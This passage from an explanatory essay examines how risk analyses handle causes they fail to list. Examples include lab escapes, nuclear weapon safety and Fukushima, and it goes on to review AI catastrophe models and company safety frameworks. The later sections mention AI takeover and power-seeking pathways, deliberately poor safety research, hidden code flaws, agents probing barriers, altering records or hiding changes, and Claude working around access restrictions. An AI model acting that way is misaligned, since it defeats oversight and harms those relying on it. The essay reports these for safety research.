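To see why this works, suppose any one of the 200 incidents hasn't happened yet. Its cause would be new only if none of the other 199 shared it, which is true of 12 incidents. So if the next incident comes from the same mixture of causes as the past ones, there is about a 6% chance that its cause will be new. With such small numbers, the count could easily have been 8 or 16 instead of 12, which would give 4% or 8%.

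The estimate depends on how finely people sort the causes. If a bear and a burglar both climb a fence, they could count as one cause (an intruder) or as two. Finer categories produce more causes seen only once, which raises the estimate even if nothing in the laboratories has changed.

Fixing problems also affects the estimate. If engineers permanently eliminated every cause the first time it appeared, each cause would appear only once, and the estimated share of future incidents with new causes would be 100%. That estimate would be correct, even though the laboratories would be getting safer. The expected number of surprises a year is this percentage multiplied by the number of incidents a year. Ten incidents a year with a 6% surprise rate produce 0.6 surprises a year, while one incident every two years with a 100% surprise rate produces 0.5.

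Even then, the result is a rate of new causes of incidents, not of disasters. Most new causes may be harmless, and the dangerous ones may be too rare to have appeared in 200 incidents.

### Counting undiscovered viruses

Biologists face the same problem with viruses. In 2008, Mark Woolhouse and colleagues plotted the number of virus species known to infect people, starting with the first discovery in 1901. Scientists were still finding more than two a year. The group estimated from the shape of the curve that between 38 and 562 species remained to be found, and that 10 to 40 of them would be found by 2020.

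Other researchers start with animals, because many human viruses come from them. In 2013, Simon Anthony and colleagues reported finding 55 viruses in repeated samples from one species of bat, the Indian flying fox. They estimated that the bats carried 58 in the viral families they had tested for. If each of the 5,486 known mammal species had 58 viruses of its own, mammals would carry about 320,000 in those families. In 2018, a group planning a worldwide search for viruses estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.7 million undiscovered viruses, of which 631,000 to 827,000 could infect people.

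Colin Carlson and colleagues objected in 2019 that many viruses infect several species, so multiplying by the number of host species counts the same virus more than once. After correcting for this, they estimated that mammals have about 40,000 viruses, of which about 10,000 are able to infect people. Their figure for potential human viruses is 60 to 80 times lower than the one from the year before, partly because the earlier figure included bird viruses.

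The count for a single bat species looks fairly reliable, because the researchers had found nearly everything their method could detect. The large disagreements arise when people extend such counts to thousands of species that nobody has sampled as thoroughly. Woolhouse's much lower figure also counts something different, since it covers viruses that scientists would recognise in human patients, not all those that could infect someone.

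None of these numbers gives the probability of a pandemic. The virus behind Covid-19 caused a pandemic without adding to the species count, because virologists put it in the same species as the virus that caused SARS.

### How wrong are scientists' error bars?

Physics also has a long record of surprises, because later experiments often reveal the right answer. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of physical constants with later, more precise ones. The later values fell outside the stated error ranges much more often than they should have. In 1941, for example, the recommended speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The true value is about 299,792, so the error was about four times the stated uncertainty.

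These physicists had allowed for the sources of error they knew about, but an error range, like a fault tree, can't include a source that nobody has thought of. Physicists also tend to look harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with the accepted value, which can keep a series of measurements wrong in the same direction.

Alexander Shlyakhter, a physicist, studied the same problem in the 1990s using forecasts of population and energy use as well as physical measurements. Large errors were far more common than they would be under a bell curve, and their frequency fell roughly exponentially with size. A simple illustrative model sets the chance of an error larger than x standard errors at e^(−x).

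| Size of error | Chance under the bell curve | Chance if it is e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 standard errors | 5% | 14% |
| More than 3 | 0.3% | 5% |
| More than 5 | 1 in 1.7 million | 0.7% |

Shlyakhter proposed using past errors in a field to widen the ranges on new estimates. For the toy laboratory, this would mean collecting old estimates of laboratory risk and checking how far they were from the truth, but the records needed are scarce, as they are for the margin ratio. The method would also widen the range in both directions, although a forgotten pathway can only make the true risk higher.

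## Can a system be shown to be safe without a complete list?

Designers don't always need to know which pathways a list leaves out. Sometimes they can sort pathways into categories that cover every possibility, or put a barrier where many pathways have to cross it, including some that nobody has described.

### Categories that leave nothing out

Categories of the form "A" and "not A" cover every case. For example, a state that uses nuclear weapons first either believes it is already under nuclear attack or does not, and Baum and colleagues divide their model in nearly this way. Physical categories can come close to guaranteeing this too. In the toy laboratory, the virus can leave only in a living body, in air, in liquid or on a solid object.

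| How the virus leaves | What the analysts thought of | Their estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a living body | Infected worker | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| In air | Ventilation | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| In liquid | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| On a solid object | Mislabelled sample | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Total | | 1% | 1.4% |

These rows cover every escape, but the analysts' total is still too low. A burglar stealing a vial belongs in the last row, and nobody considered burglars when choosing the 0.2%. The empty row is more helpful because it prompts the analysts to ask about drains, the likely pathway at Pirbright. Categories of the form "not A" are less helpful. "Not believing it is under attack", for example, is also a residual branch, and its probability is just as hard to estimate.

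Complete categories are most useful when someone can count the events in them without knowing the causes, as NORAD did with its false alarms. They can also show where one measure would deal with a whole group of pathways. If leaders always waited for a nuclear explosion before launching, a false alarm on a screen could not start a nuclear war by itself, whether it came from a faulty chip, a training tape or a hacker.

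### Nuclear weapons in accidents nobody described

American engineers took this approach to nuclear weapons after finding that they couldn't list every possible accident. Early bombs were fairly safe in a crash because crews kept the nuclear material separate until shortly before use. From the late 1950s, weapons came fully assembled, so switches had to keep electricity away from the detonators.

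In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts that the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. A single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Some of the mechanisms were sensors meant to detect a deliberate drop, but an accidental drop produces much the same readings.

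Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the weapons' safety systems, then tested components in fires and other harsh conditions. Donnell explains in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011) that earlier designers had assumed that soldered joints would come apart, or that a short circuit would disable the bomb. In the tests, circuit boards melted and made new connections, and electricity reached places it was never supposed to. Sandia's engineers filled a "burned board room" with the results to persuade managers and visiting defence officials.

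They concluded that a weapon should be safe in an accident whether or not its designers had considered that accident. Their design has three principles:

- **Isolation:** a barrier surrounds the parts needed for a nuclear explosion and keeps out any energy that could set them off.
- **Incompatibility:** the switches through the barrier, called strong links, respond only to signals that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. One kind needs a complex pattern that the weapon itself does not store, and a wrong pattern locks it permanently.
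- **Inoperability:** a part that the weapon needs in order to explode, called a weak link, fails permanently before the barrier does.

The third principle is needed because no barrier can survive every fire. Suppose the weak link fails at 300°C and the barrier at 600°C (both figures are invented). A fire that heats them together will disable the weapon before breaching the barrier, whether it started with jet fuel, lightning or something nobody has thought of. The designers need to know how a few materials behave when heated, which is much easier to establish than a list of every possible fire. They must also ensure that the barrier can't heat up much faster than the weak link.

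The standard, set in 1968, allows at most a one in a million chance of a nuclear explosion per accident. Because the limit applies to each accident, nobody has to estimate how often bombers crash. But testing can't confirm a probability that small. Donnell counts 32 accidents that burned or detonated a weapon's conventional explosive or spread radioactivity, and none caused even a partial nuclear explosion. By the rule used earlier for the 80 quiet years, that record only rules out probabilities above about 9% per accident. The evidence is weaker still because some of those weapons did not have their nuclear material installed.

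The one in a million comes from multiplication. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), by a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, credits each strong link with a failure rate below one in a thousand, so two give one in a million. As Weaver warns, this is valid only if their failures are truly independent. If c is the chance that an accident defeats all the barriers together, and p is the chance that each one fails separately, then with two barriers

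chance of failure = c + (1 − c) × p × p

| Accidents per million that defeat all barriers together | Failures per million with two barriers | With three barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 101 | 100 |

A third barrier makes the weapon a thousand times safer if the barriers share no weakness, but it makes almost no difference in the bottom row. The designers no longer need a list of accidents, but they do need to know every way around the barriers, so completeness uncertainty is now mostly uncertainty about c. This second list is shorter, but it can also have gaps.

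The Drell panel worried about one such gap. Strong links keep out stray electricity, but a violent impact can set off a warhead's conventional explosive directly. A separate rule requires that a detonation starting at any single point have less than a one in a million chance of producing a nuclear explosion. But the warheads on the Trident II missile sit around a rocket motor whose propellant can detonate, and the panel feared that fragments might hit a warhead at several points at once. New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that some warheads had a higher risk of accidental nuclear explosion than experts had believed. Two decades later, Donnell reported that designers had to evaluate the possibility of accidental detonations starting at several points, but that no design requirement yet covered them.

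The barriers also can't prevent a detonation if somebody sends the correct signal by mistake. If a president orders a launch because of a false warning, the weapons will work as intended. At a 2012 workshop that Weaver describes, most participants were not greatly concerned about the safety of existing warheads and worried far more about command and control, cost and security. The safety design is strong evidence that warheads are safe in plane crashes and fires, but it provides little evidence about the total risk of nuclear war.

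### How regulators cover what the model leaves out

The NRC has a broader version of the same strategy for reactors. Drouin and colleagues list five principles for deciding whether a plant may make a change. The plant must comply with existing regulations, keep its defence in depth, keep its safety margins, show that any added risk is acceptable, and monitor the results. Only the principle about added risk relies mainly on the PRA's estimate. Nobody can analyse an unknown way of failing, so protection against it has to come from defence in depth, margins and monitoring.

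Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that a failure in one does not cause a disaster. At a reactor, these include the metal tubes around the fuel, the reactor vessel, the containment building and emergency plans. A safety margin is spare capacity, as when a vessel can withstand more pressure than engineers expect in the worst accident they analyse. (NASA's margins, by contrast, are numbers added to a risk estimate.) Monitoring lets operators notice when the plant isn't behaving as the analysis assumed, and correct the problem.

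This package can reduce the unknown risk even if no one has identified its source. But it doesn't measure that risk, so a regulator can't use it to work out how many layers are enough or how much risk remains after adding one.

### One wave, many layers

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 is a clear case of several layers of protection failing together. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power lines, and the reactors shut down as designed. Then a tsunami came over the seawall and flooded the underground switchboard and the emergency generators (International House of Japan, 2026). The plant lost the power it needed to cool its reactors, and three of them melted down. Water also reached some of the backup batteries and the monitoring systems, so operators could not see what was happening inside the reactors, according to Gil's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*.

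The plant had 13 emergency diesel generators, and only one could still deliver power after the wave. If each generator had an independent one in 20 chance of failing (an invented figure), the chance of losing a particular 12 together would be about one in four quadrillion. That calculation didn't apply because the failures weren't independent: the same wave stopped all 12 from delivering power. The generator that kept working was cooled by air instead of seawater, and its switchboard stayed dry. Two other air-cooled generators also survived, but they couldn't deliver power because their switchboards had flooded.

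A later report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), summarised in SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, concluded that defence in depth is still valid but that its layers need more independence and diversity. The surviving generator supports this advice, but engineers can only make layers independent if they recognise what the layers share. Different cooling systems did not help where the same water reached the switchboards.

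Fukushima is weaker evidence about unknown pathways, because people knew about the tsunami risk. The Japan Times (2015) reported that the IAEA criticised the plant's owner, TEPCO, and its regulators for failing to prevent the disaster despite knowing that a large tsunami could hit the plant. A hazard nobody had considered could defeat the layers at least as easily, since nobody would have tried to protect them against it.

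### When does monitoring come too late?

Monitoring reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results. TEPCO's estimates of possible tsunami heights had risen before the Fukushima accident, but according to the IAEA report, as quoted by the International Business Times, the company took no interim measures and the regulator did not make it act promptly.

It worked, narrowly, at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) uses this as an example of completeness uncertainty, under the heading "unknown unknowns". The corrosion looks more like an underappreciated risk, because engineers already knew that boric acid corrodes steel, and the course describes known leaks where people had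 badly underestimated how fast the acid would do so.

The value of monitoring depends on how often a hidden fault gives a warning before it causes a disaster. If a fault produces warnings at rate w and disasters at rate d, the chance that a warning comes first is

w / (w + d)

If a fault causes 19 minor leaks for every disaster, there is a 95% chance that a leak comes first. If it is as likely to cause a disaster as a leak, the chance is only 50%. Even when a leak comes first, the engineers have to understand it and repair the fault in time. Some faults give almost no warning. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, point out that tests of separate subsystems tend not to reveal complex interactions between them, and that testing a whole spacecraft often enough in real flight conditions usually costs too much.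 These interactions therefore tend to stay hidden until they cause an accident.

### Defences against an unnamed pathogen

A new disease infects a few people before it infects millions, so there is usually a warning, but the problem is noticing it in time. An ordinary laboratory test detects only one virus or a short list of them. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a virus nobody was looking for. Chinese scientists used it in January 2020 to identify the Covid-19 virus in fluid from a patient's lungs.

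Researchers can use the same method on sewage. Suppose that when 1% of a city's people catch a new virus in a week, one in ten million genetic fragments in the sewage comes from that virus. A billion fragments would then include about 100 from the virus. If only 0.01% of people had caught it, there would be about one, which is easy to miss. Software can compare the fragments with known pathogens, but that requires a list. It can also look for sequences that become steadily more common, which requires no list but takes several samples and more time.

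These systems were still small in 2025. SecureBio, an American nonprofit, was sequencing sewage from several US cities. Britain was expanding a programme that sequences samples from hospital patients with severe respiratory infections. It had announced in late 2024 that the programme would grow from 10 sites to as many as 30. A network with few sites could easily miss the early weeks of an outbreak that starts elsewhere.

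Vaccine developers can also prepare before they know the pathogen. With messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, they can change the genetic instructions and keep most of the manufacturing process. Research on one virus helps with its relatives. Work on the coronavirus that causes MERS had already shown how to stabilise the protein that Covid-19 vaccines would target. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine about nine weeks after scientists published the new virus's genome, but trials and approval took until December 2020. CEPI wants to cut the time from genome to a vaccine ready for emergency use to 100 days.

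American support for this approach fell sharply in 2025. In August, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The department had already announced $500 million for vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses, and planned to start trials of a universal flu vaccine in 2026. That method can also be adapted to other viruses, but manufacturers have to grow each one, which makes it less suited to an unexpected virus. In December 2025, CEPI agreed to help pay for a late-stage trial of a Moderna bird flu vaccine that the US government had stopped funding.

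A single pathogen could get past both sewage monitoring and rapid vaccines. HIV spread for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981, because most infected people stay well for years. It spreads through blood and sex, and very little of it reaches sewage. Researchers have known its genome since 1985 and have tried many types of vaccine, including mRNA, but they still have no effective one.

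## How do AI risk models treat pathways they do not list?

People who model AI risk usually acknowledge leaving pathways out, but they rarely allow for this in their estimates. Some include "other" branches without giving them a probability. Others model a few scenarios in detail and don't try to estimate the total risk.

### A fault tree full of "other" branches

Barrett and Baum, who also helped model nuclear launches on a false warning, drew an early fault tree for AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). The paper considers one family of pathways, in which people build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, and the AI becomes far more intelligent than humans, gains enough power to take over the world, and uses that power to cause a global catastrophe.

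Six conditions, joined by an AND gate, must all hold: a seed AI can reach superintelligence, somebody builds one, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, it does not develop them by itself, and nothing deters it from acting.

The tree has six kinds of catch-all below these conditions. For example, the seed AI could be an artificial general intelligence, a specialist in AI research, a partial or complete emulation of a human brain, or something else. Nothing in the tree, including the catch-alls, has a probability, because Barrett and Baum thought that rigorous estimates would take much more research.

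If somebody filled in the other numbers and left the catch-alls at zero, the total could be too low or too high. An unlisted kind of seed AI is an extra pathway, so ignoring it lowers the total. Another catch-all covers unlisted ways of making the AI's goals safe, and ignoring those raises the total, just as forgetting the isolation rule did in the toy laboratory.

In one part of the tree, leaving out an item could make the estimated risk either too high or too low. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the seed AI, the fourth being "other". They don't know whether one kind would be enough or the AI would need all four, so they label the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing (an invented figure). Leaving out "other" would then raise the calculated chance of overall failure from 6.25% to 12.5% if one measure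 is enough, but lower it from 93.75% to 87.5% if all are needed.

| | Chance of failure with all four measures | Chance if the modeller forgets the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| One working measure is enough | 6% | 12.5% (too high) |
| The AI needs all four | 94% | 87.5% (too low) |

The catch-alls also cover only pathways beneath the six conditions. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that AI could do great harm in other ways, but their tree has no branch for an AI that never improves itself.

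### One pathway or many?

Kaj Sotala's 2018 chapter on "disjunctive" scenarios covers a wider range of pathways. It describes several ways an AI could become dangerously capable and several ways it could gain autonomy, and argues that many combinations of these could end in disaster. Sotala also uses a lower threshold than Barrett and Baum, counting any AI with enough of an advantage to cause a catastrophe, even if it couldn't take over the world. But the chapter has no residual branch for unlisted scenarios and gives no total probability. Adding up probabilities for the listed scenarios would leave out any unlisted ones, and could count some of the risk twice where scenarios overlap.

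*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) estimates the probability of a single pathway. It divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people at tasks that bring power | 65% |
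| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

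The chain has neither a residual branch nor an exhaustive division. Carlsmith notes that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in lots of other ways, so if the six numbers are about right, 5% is too low as an estimate of the total risk from AI. It could also be too low for power-seeking alone, because careless developers might release power-seeking systems even if the third premise were false and safe systems were only slightly harder to build. On Carlsmith's numbers, there is a 31% chance that the first two premises are true and the third is false. If power-seeking AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in that case (an invented figure), the estimate for power-seeking would rise from 5% to about 8%. If it had a 1% chance, the estimate would hardly change.

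Also in 2022, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project combined many of these arguments in software that can take probabilities as inputs. The model covers different routes to advanced AI, how suddenly progress might come, and several ways of losing control. It is useful for seeing how a disagreement about one question affects the others. However, the team built it from existing literature and conversations with experts, so it would probably omit a pathway that nobody had argued about, and any total risk calculated from it would be too low.

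### Sorting harms by who is responsible

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tried to make an exhaustive taxonomy of the ways AI could harm society on a large scale. They thought earlier work had concentrated too much on a single misaligned system. Their decision tree asks who is responsible for the harm and what they expected, which gives six types:

- Many groups build or use the technology, and no one of them is responsible for the result.
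- An AI has a large impact that its creators did not expect it to have.
- The creators expected a large impact, but it turns out worse than they intended.
- The creators know about the harm and allow it as a side effect, for instance of making money.
- Criminals use AI to do harm.
- States use AI to do harm, for instance in war.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes this scheme as based on fault tree analysis. Unlike the models above, the scheme can cover a technology nobody has invented yet, because its creators will also either expect the harm or not.

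The taxonomy gives no probabilities, so its omissions can't bias a total. If someone estimated a probability for each type, the result could still be much too low. For example, someone estimating the risk from criminals would probably think only of crimes they had read about, much as the toy laboratory's analysts overlooked the burglar.

### Sampling instead of listing

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) assume that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. Assessors using their method sample the possibilities with a taxonomy, which covers the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access, and the parts of society it could affect.

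For each item, the assessors imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harms from things the AI does badly and from things it does well. This resembles a HAZOP, with the taxonomy in place of the guide words. There is no general rule for when to stop. The assessors have to explain why they think they have sampled enough for each item.

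They then give each scenario a severity level and a likelihood band, which a table converts into a risk level from 0 to 9. The final report card shows the highest level in each group of scenarios instead of adding the risks together. This can understate the risk even if no scenario is missing. Ten independent scenarios that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same harm have a combined chance of about 1%, but the highest single figure is still 1 in 1,000. But the highest figure is also less sensitive to gaps than a sum would be, since leaving out nine of the ten scenarios would not change it. It changes only if the worst scenario is missing, and an unfamiliar pathway could well be the worst.

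Where assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the method uses the highest estimate, which raises the result. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend an "ample buffer" for risks that nobody knows about or understands. This is the same idea as NASA's margin, but they give no ratio for setting the buffer's size.

### A leak set to zero

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has gone furthest in quantifying AI scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues apply its method mainly to cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They first estimate these without AI, then estimate how much AI would change them.

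Some steps of an attack can succeed in more than one way. A hacker might trick an employee or exploit a software flaw, for example, so the two meet at an OR gate. Modellers normally add a "leak" term here, which is the probability that the step succeeds in a way the model doesn't include. With a leak of L, the chance of success is

P = 1 − (1 − L) × (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × …

where p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities for the listed ways. In the toy laboratory, a leak of 0.4% would raise the yearly chance of an escape from 1% to the correct 1.4%.

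Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak is important and that they haven't included every path to success, but they set the leak to zero to keep this first version simple. At an OR gate, that can only lower the estimate. Because they state this choice openly, others can reverse it, though they would need a way to choose L.

Adding detail can make this problem worse. An expert who estimates how likely a state's hackers are to get into a network can allow for methods that nobody has named. Once the modellers divide that step into named methods, the estimate covers only those. Murray and colleagues therefore keep a step whole when dividing it would add more error than it removes. This makes sense, but experts may also underestimate an undivided step, as the doctors studied by Redelmeier and colleagues underestimated the probability of unlisted diagnoses.

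The leak would only cover missing ways of carrying out an attack that is already in the model, not whole kinds of attack that the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues' types of attacker, target and method can be combined in 560 ways, and they model far fewer. They admit that their selection favours kinds of attack that have been common in the past, so it could miss novel ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI worm. They think novel attacks are a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. New kinds of attack have less time to appear over such a short period, but "fairly small" is still a guess about the size of an "other" branch.

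The models give no figure for total risk, because modelling scenarios in enough detail meant covering fewer of them. Anyone who wants to compare the modelled scenarios with a limit on damage from all cyberattacks has to decide what share of the total risk they represent. If the share is a fifth, a limit of $1 billion a year for all attacks becomes $200 million for the modelled ones, and if it is a half, $500 million. This share is the completeness factor that Everett and Dezfuli used for rockets, but here there is no equivalent of a launch record to base it on.

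Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert would notice mistakes in one of their models. They falsified three of its 12 probabilities before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that experts can catch wrong numbers, but they did not test whether the expert would notice a deleted step or pathway.

### Are these estimates lower bounds?

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), who include several SaferAI researchers, report on a workshop with 22 experts. They suggest that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on the risk, because each covers only some of the scenarios. They also find no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. A lower bound may be enough for choosing which defence to fund first, but a regulator checking whether the risk is below a limit needs an upper bound.

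A model's estimate may not even be a lower bound on the total risk. As with Hellman's estimate for a Cuban crisis, it is a lower bound only if the numbers in the model are about right. Jackson and colleagues point out that most models assume fixed defences, although real defenders adapt. A model that ignores this could overestimate the risk from the attacks it includes by more than the risk it leaves out.

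They recommend building several models with different assumptions, and think agreement between the models should increase confidence. It should if the models could have disagreed, but modellers who start from the same published scenarios can overlook the same things, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Their models would then agree on a total that is too low.

### What do companies have to look for?

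In the European Union, developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also search for others. Validaitor, a company that helps businesses comply with AI rules, says developers must list potential risks from broad types, such as those to public health, fundamental rights or the stability of society.

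The Code requires developers to look beyond a fixed list, but it includes no allowance for risks the search misses. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers have to repeat the process until the risk is acceptable "across all identified risks". Unidentified risks are left out of that test, so a developer who searches less thoroughly may find it easier to pass. To prevent this, the Code requires methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. However, as Jackson and colleagues note, it doesn't define the state of the art.

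OpenAI once set itself a similar duty. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk and added "unknown unknowns" as another. The company accepted that its list was almost certainly incomplete and committed to searching continually for new categories. Like Disease X, the "unknown unknowns" category stood for unlisted risks but had no probability attached.

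OpenAI (2025) still mentioned "unknown unknowns" in a February update. In April, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a sharper focus on specific risks. The second version of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability is tracked only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A second group, called Research Categories, is for risks that don't yet qualify.

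An unknown risk can't meet these criteria, because nobody can measure a risk they haven't identified. The company can still add a risk once somebody finds it, and a category with no tests or limits may not have achieved much. But the old commitment required the company to search for new risks, and outsiders could ask what it had found.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that most of the structured work on scenarios in AI safety has gone into safety cases. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Wisakanto and colleagues worry that developers can make the argument easier by defining that use too narrowly, which excludes some risks before anyone has assessed them.

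Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, from October 2025, was limited to whether the company's models might contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. It examined specific pathways, such as doing deliberately poor safety research or planting hidden flaws in code. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR, an independent evaluator, agreed. Their agreement is useful evidence about the listed pathways but weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a reviewer who has read the company's list is more likely to share its gaps than one who drew up a separate list first.

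### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a pathway that many of these models lack. Governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives them a reason to look after people's interests even where voting and consumer choice work badly. As AI takes over more of the work, that reason weakens. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can ignore its citizens more easily than one that relies on taxing their wages.

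Competition keeps the process going, because a company that insists on slower human decisions loses business to one that doesn't. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others, since companies with more money can influence laws and culture in their favour. In the end, people could permanently lose their influence over society, and perhaps the means to survive, even if no AI system plots against them.

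One objection is that people whose AI systems faithfully serve them could use those systems to notice the trend and stop it. If so, the pathway requires AI systems that don't faithfully serve people, and estimates of misalignment risk may already include some of its risk. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that noticing the trend may not be enough, because anyone who holds back alone loses out to competitors.

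| Model or framework | Is there a place for this pathway? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | No | A self-improving AI has to gain the power to take over the world |
| Sotala | Partly | The scenarios include a gradual shift of power to AI systems |
| Carlsmith | No | AI systems have to seek power |
| MTAIR | Perhaps | It covers loss of control and AI made up of many systems |
| Critch and Russell | Yes | No single group has to be responsible for the harm |
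| Wisakanto and colleagues | Yes | The categories include economic and political breakdown |
| Murray and colleagues | No | They make no claim to cover diffuse risks that build up over time |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if a developer lists it | Developers have to consider risks to society |
| OpenAI's framework, 2023 | Yes | It could count as an "unknown unknown" |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Probably not | The danger would be hard to measure |

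None of Barrett and Baum's catch-alls would have covered this pathway. Barrett and Baum also assume, for the sake of the analysis, that humanity's loss of control over its own future is not a catastrophe in itself, so their model would have excluded the outcome too. Carlsmith's last two premises cover permanent disempowerment, but his argument reaches it only through what *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) summarises as capable, misaligned systems seeking power to achieve their goals.

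Two years before Kulveit and colleagues described this pathway, Critch and Russell illustrated the first type in their taxonomy with a story about AI-run companies that trade mostly with one another until people can no longer control them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a similar slow loss of influence in 2019. The pathway was therefore known by 2025, and its absence from the later models was mostly a choice about scope. Garrick criticized reactor studies for the same kind of omission.

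Having a place for the pathway doesn't guarantee a sensible estimate of its risk. Wisakanto and colleagues' method assesses one AI system at a time, while gradual disempowerment involves thousands of systems in many companies. Each assessor could reasonably conclude that their own system adds almost nothing, so every report card would look reassuring even if the systems together posed a serious risk.

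Gradual disempowerment is also hard to draw because it is a loop, in which people who have lost some influence find it harder to keep the rest. Fault trees have no loops, and neither do standard Bayesian networks, the diagrams of linked probabilities that Murray and colleagues use to combine their estimates. Jackson and colleagues note that modellers can represent a loop by repeating parts of the network for successive periods, but every repetition adds numbers to estimate. These would include how much influence people lose in each decade and how likely they are to win it back.

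## Would these techniques work for AI?

Modellers could add gradual disempowerment to their models of AI catastrophe, because people have already described it. Pathways that nobody has described are harder to include. They matter more if AI disasters would mostly happen in new ways than if most would be variations on familiar ones, and there are good arguments for both views.

### Is most of the risk in new pathways?

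These techniques may work less well for AI because AI systems change quickly. A reactor pump works much as it did last year, so records of its past failures stay useful. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model can fail in ways the old one couldn't. Rocket engineers flew the same design dozens of times and fixed what went wrong, while AI developers partly start again with each generation.

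AI agents can also search for a way around a barrier, which a fire can't do. Suppose a barrier has 100 possible gaps, each with a 1% chance of being open. An accident that hits one of them at random gets through 1% of the time. An agent that tries them all gets through 63% of the time, because it needs only one to be open. If engineers find and close half of the gaps, the risk from the accident halves, but the agent still gets through about 40% of the time. The gaps that engineers miss therefore matter much more when an agent is searching for them.

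And people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. Ajeya Cotra helped investigate a July 2026 break-in by AI agents, described below. Cotra called it a major warning shot on the blog Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last one.

On the other hand, disasters may have far fewer final steps than first steps. An AI system could help someone start a pandemic in thousands of ways, but in all of them somebody has to obtain a pathogen and release it. A company that screens every order for synthetic DNA guards against many routes it hasn't identified, much as a weak link keeps a warhead from detonating in fires that nobody anticipated. This approach works best for physical disasters, because gradual disempowerment has no single step that anyone could guard.

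Small AI failures are also common and easy to study. The NRC's records contain 163 reactor near misses from 12 years. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search on a far larger scale by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Researchers can also put the same model in the same situation thousands of times. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records or hiding a change to code, so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. AI systems can themselves help look for missing pathways.

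The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one mostly addresses how a disaster would start and the other the steps it would have to pass through. AI systems will almost certainly keep failing in new ways. New pathways would account for most of the risk only if they avoided the steps that people guard, or if there were no such steps.

### Three surprises

If new pathways dominate, recent incidents should look unlike anything on older lists of AI dangers. Three sets of events give a rough test.

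The most recent is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), which describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers the impact of the cases it has found so far to be minimal.

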